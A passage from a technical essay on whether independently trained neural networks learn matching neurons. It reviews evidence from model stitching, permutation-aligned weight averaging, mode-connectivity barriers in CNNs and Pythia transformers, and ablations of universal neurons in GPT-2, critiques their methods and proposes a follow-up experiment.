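When neurons could only be reordered, the stitched networks lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at every layer but one. With an unrestricted linear map, they lost almost none. The loss from reordering peaked at the third of the four ReLU layers, so that layer must be the exception. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so a drop from 91.3% to 81.3% preserves 88% of the accuracy above chance.

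An arbitrary pairing would do much worse. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks from two other CIFAR-10 classifier designs without any map, which pairs channels by position. The average cross-entropy, a measure of how far the predictions are from the receiving network's own, was 4.69 for one design and 6.99 for the other. Both are worse than the 2.30 that would result from assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

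Godfrey and colleagues instead compared reordering with low-rank maps, which squeeze a layer into a few dimensions. The low-rank maps lost much more accuracy, even though they have more adjustable numbers than a reordering has scale factors. However, a rank-one map reduces all the channels at each position to a single number, so it would do badly even between two identical networks. A better control would be to rotate one network's layer at random and then search for the best reordering.

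Training the map on the task can also overstate similarity. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that linear maps trained this way can make very distant layers look highly similar. Within a single network, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. They recommend fitting the map to the activations instead. A map that can only reorder and rescale has much less freedom to produce a new solution, so the problem is probably smaller in Godfrey and colleagues' test, but nobody has measured it there.

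The same Myrtle-CNNs show how far accuracy and variance can diverge. Godfrey and colleagues scored the similarity of layers after the best reordering and rescaling. In the first ReLU layer the score was 0.62, against 0.77 when they allowed rotations. In the third it was 0.44, against 0.51. The reordering score equals

1 − √((1 − r̄)/2),

where r̄ is the average correlation between paired channels, provided that the activations are centred. (If they are not, the true correlations are probably lower.) The scores therefore correspond to average correlations of about 0.71 and 0.38. Squaring these gives average predicted variances of at least 51% in the first layer and at least 14% in the third.

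Later layers can do well with such inputs because they add up many channels. Suppose 50 channels in one network all carry the same signal, and each has a partner that correlates with it at 0.38. If the rest of each partner's activity is unrelated to the signal and to the other partners, it largely cancels when the next layer adds the partners up. The sum then predicts 89% of the signal's variance, compared with 14% for a single partner. Real channels are less redundant, but the example shows why poorly matched pairs can still support a good classifier.

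Csiszárik and colleagues found a similar separation with linear maps. As they trained a map on the task, the stitched network improved, but the map reproduced a smaller share of the variance. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the map to make its output less similar to the original layer's. Centred kernel alignment fell from 1 to below 0.7, with essentially no change in accuracy.

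Accuracy is also a coarse measure of what a network computes. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each pair began with identical weights, learned two tasks in opposite orders and then trained on the same data for 50,000 steps. The two groups averaged 98.48% and 98.32% accuracy, but paired networks disagreed on 2.93% of the images. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which limits disagreement to 3.2% at these error rates, so the paired networks' mistakes hardly overlapped. This shows that a stitched network could match the original's accuracy while making different decisions. It does not show how much networks trained from independent seeds would differ, because these pairs shared their starting weights.

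### Averaging the weights after reordering

Averaging is a harder test than stitching in one respect, because every layer has to fit at once. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of reordering network B to fit network A. One minimises the squared difference between the two networks' activations, layer by layer, much as Li and colleagues did with correlations. Another trains the ordering directly to lower the loss of the halfway blend, which gave the best results but took by far the most computing time. The third, weight matching, needs no data:

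1. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed.
2. Score every possible pair of neurons in that layer by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are.
3. Find the matching with the highest total score and reorder B's layer to fit.
4. Go through the other layers in the same way, and repeat until nothing changes.

The repetition is necessary because reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard once a network has more than two layers of weights, so the procedure can stop at an order that isn't the best. It is fast, though, taking 33 seconds for ResNet50. In a handful of tests where network B was a shuffled copy of network A, the procedure recovered the exact order in three or four passes.

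Weight matching produced the zero barrier between wide ResNet20s mentioned earlier, the first such result for independently trained ResNets. All three methods also removed the barrier for networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on handwritten digits. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the ResNet result needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures, including VGGs on handwritten digits and ConvNeXt, whose design allows few reorderings.

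They also blended the weights of two ResNet20s, each trained on 80% of the CIFAR-100 examples from half the classes and 20% from the other half. On the full test set, the blend had a lower loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, which may account for some of the lower loss. Averaging the two networks' outputs still worked better than averaging their weights.

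A high barrier after reordering does not prove that two networks compute different things. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks, each with two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to detect when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive.

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 − x₁, ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₂) | −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) |
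| Network B | ReLU(x₁), 1 + x₂ | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₂) | −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) |

The networks compute the same function, and their second hidden layers are identical. But A applies its cut-off to x₂ in the first layer and to x₁ in the second, while B does the reverse. If we average the weights without reordering, all the weights into both hidden layers cancel. The averaged network then outputs −1 for every input, so it misses all the positive cases, which are a quarter of the inputs. The other three orderings fail too.

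Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that ordinary training must favour solutions that can be blended, since some can't be. They also point out that a good ordering may exist even when a search fails to find one, because there are far too many orderings to check. *Model Merging* (2026) adds that barriers can stay high even after good alignment if the networks' activation statistics are incompatible. Jordan and colleagues' rescaling addresses this problem.

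A low barrier also does not prove that neurons match. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks, without reordering their neurons, improves the blend until it performs as well as the originals. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that wide networks tolerate the other network's weights as noise.

Reordering reduces the width required to connect two networks. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) connected two VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 at their normal width after temperature calibration, which divides all the output scores by one constant. Calibration changes the network's confidence but not its top-ranked class, so the result disregards any barrier caused only by poorly calibrated confidence. As the title suggests, the search did not simply match the most similar neurons, so its success is weaker evidence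 of one-to-one correspondence than a successful blend based on matched activations would be.

### Transformers need more than reordering

In transformers, reordering alone removes only part of the barrier. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) trained two four-layer language models with 10 million parameters from different seeds. Reordering one model's coordinates lowered the barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and allowing sign flips as well lowered it to 0.42. The models had trained for only 1,000 steps, so fully trained models might behave differently.

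In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found the first low- and zero-barrier paths between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models. They allowed rotations and other invertible maps wherever these leave the network's function unchanged.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models. They still only reorder the MLP neurons, but they rotate the residual stream and apply invertible maps inside the attention heads. They choose all of these by comparing weights in the simplest version, and in the learned versions they train the rotations and attention maps to lower the blended model's loss. The table gives the remaining barriers on Wikipedia text.

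| Alignment | Pythia-14M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned for one model (Theus and colleagues' method) | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned for both models | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 6.04 multiplies perplexity by about 420, while one of 0.18 raises it by about 20%. Weight matching barely helped in Pythia-160M and made the blend worse in the two largest models. This weight matching already includes a rotation, so these figures do not show what reordering alone would achieve. Model size alone does not explain the barrier, which stayed low for Pythia-6.9B but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size from another family.

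Weight matching paired the MLP neurons, and this pairing stayed fixed in all the learned versions, so the barrier could fall to 0.18 without any mixing of MLP neurons. This is encouraging for one-to-one correspondence, but it doesn't show that the paired neurons were alike, because the learned maps have many adjustable numbers and were trained directly to produce a good blend. When Li and Shen switched off the maps inside the attention heads, the barrier for Pythia-160M doubled to 0.37. They did not report a similar test with randomly paired MLP neurons, which would show how much the low barrier depends on the pairing.

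### Removing the universal neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* approached the question from the output. It set the MLP activations of universal neurons to zero and measured the increase in loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original predictions P and its new ones Q:

KL = average over tokens of Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. The value is zero if the predictions do not change. Removing the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the predictions substantially. Removing the non-universal neurons changed them very little, and the same pattern appeared with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

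According to the paper, the comparison removed all the non-universal neurons, and the paper describes no sample equal in size to the universal set. In GPT-2 small at the last checkpoint, the non-universal neurons would number about 34,800, compared with about 2,100 universal ones. If the description is accurate, 94% of the MLP neurons could be removed with little effect. That would be a much stronger result than the paper's own conclusion that universal neurons are core components, and it would need to be replicated, with the resulting losses stated in numbers, before anyone relies on it.

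If the comparison actually removed equal numbers of neurons from each group, the conclusion would be much weaker, because such an experiment compares the importance of individual neurons and doesn't measure each group's share of the computation. Suppose each universal neuron contributed five times as much as each of the others. Removing 2,100 universal neurons would then do five times as much damage as removing 2,100 others, yet the universal neurons would supply only 23% of the total contribution.

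In the study, removing universal neurons from the first layer alone caused far more damage than removing them from any single deeper layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so an error there can spread through the whole model. The overall result may therefore largely reflect the first layer's universal neurons rather than universal neurons throughout the network.

Large weights are another possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing such neurons is likely to do damage whether or not they appear in other networks. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average activity, which later layers may rely on as a constant. A better comparison would match the universal neurons in each layer with the same number of non-universal neurons that have similar weights and activity, and replace each removed neuron's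 activity with its mean. It would also report the result without the first layer.

Even then, ablation would measure only how much a network depends on its universal neurons, not whether their partners in another network could replace them.

### The same kind of network under different measures

The most complete measurements come from small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In Myrtle-CNN, paired channels predict at least 51% of the variance in the first ReLU layer and at least 14% in the third, while stitching through a permutation preserves at least 88% of the accuracy above chance at every layer except the third. In ResNet20 at normal width, averaging the networks after reordering still leaves a barrier. These results are compatible because stitching replaces one layer and leaves the rest of the receiving network intact, whereas averaging disturbs every layer, so small mismatches build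 up.

Three tests of Pythia-160M gave results that look even further apart, but they examined different parts of the model or allowed different changes to it. In Gurnee and colleagues' test, only 1.26% of its neurons were universal. In Nelson and colleagues' comparison, reordering left almost three times as much variance unexplained as a linear map did. Li and Shen, however, blended two copies with a barrier of 0.18 without mixing any MLP neurons. A neuron can fall well short of the universal threshold and still have a partner good enough for averaging, especially when the rest of the model has been trained to make the average work.

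No study has directly measured the share of a language model's computation that survives reordering. One way would be to run two copies on the same text and replace each MLP neuron's activation in one copy with the rescaled activation of its partner in the other. If L₀ is the original loss, L₁ the loss after the replacement and L₂ the loss when every MLP neuron is fixed at its mean, the preserved share is

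(L₂ − L₁)/(L₂ − L₀).

With losses of 3.0, 3.5 and 5.0, for example, the share would be 75%. Repeating the test with random pairs would show how much of this share depends on the matching, and repeating it with a linear map would show how much reordering misses. Using only the universal neurons' partners, and fixing all other neurons at their means, would show how much of the computation the universal neurons can do by themselves.
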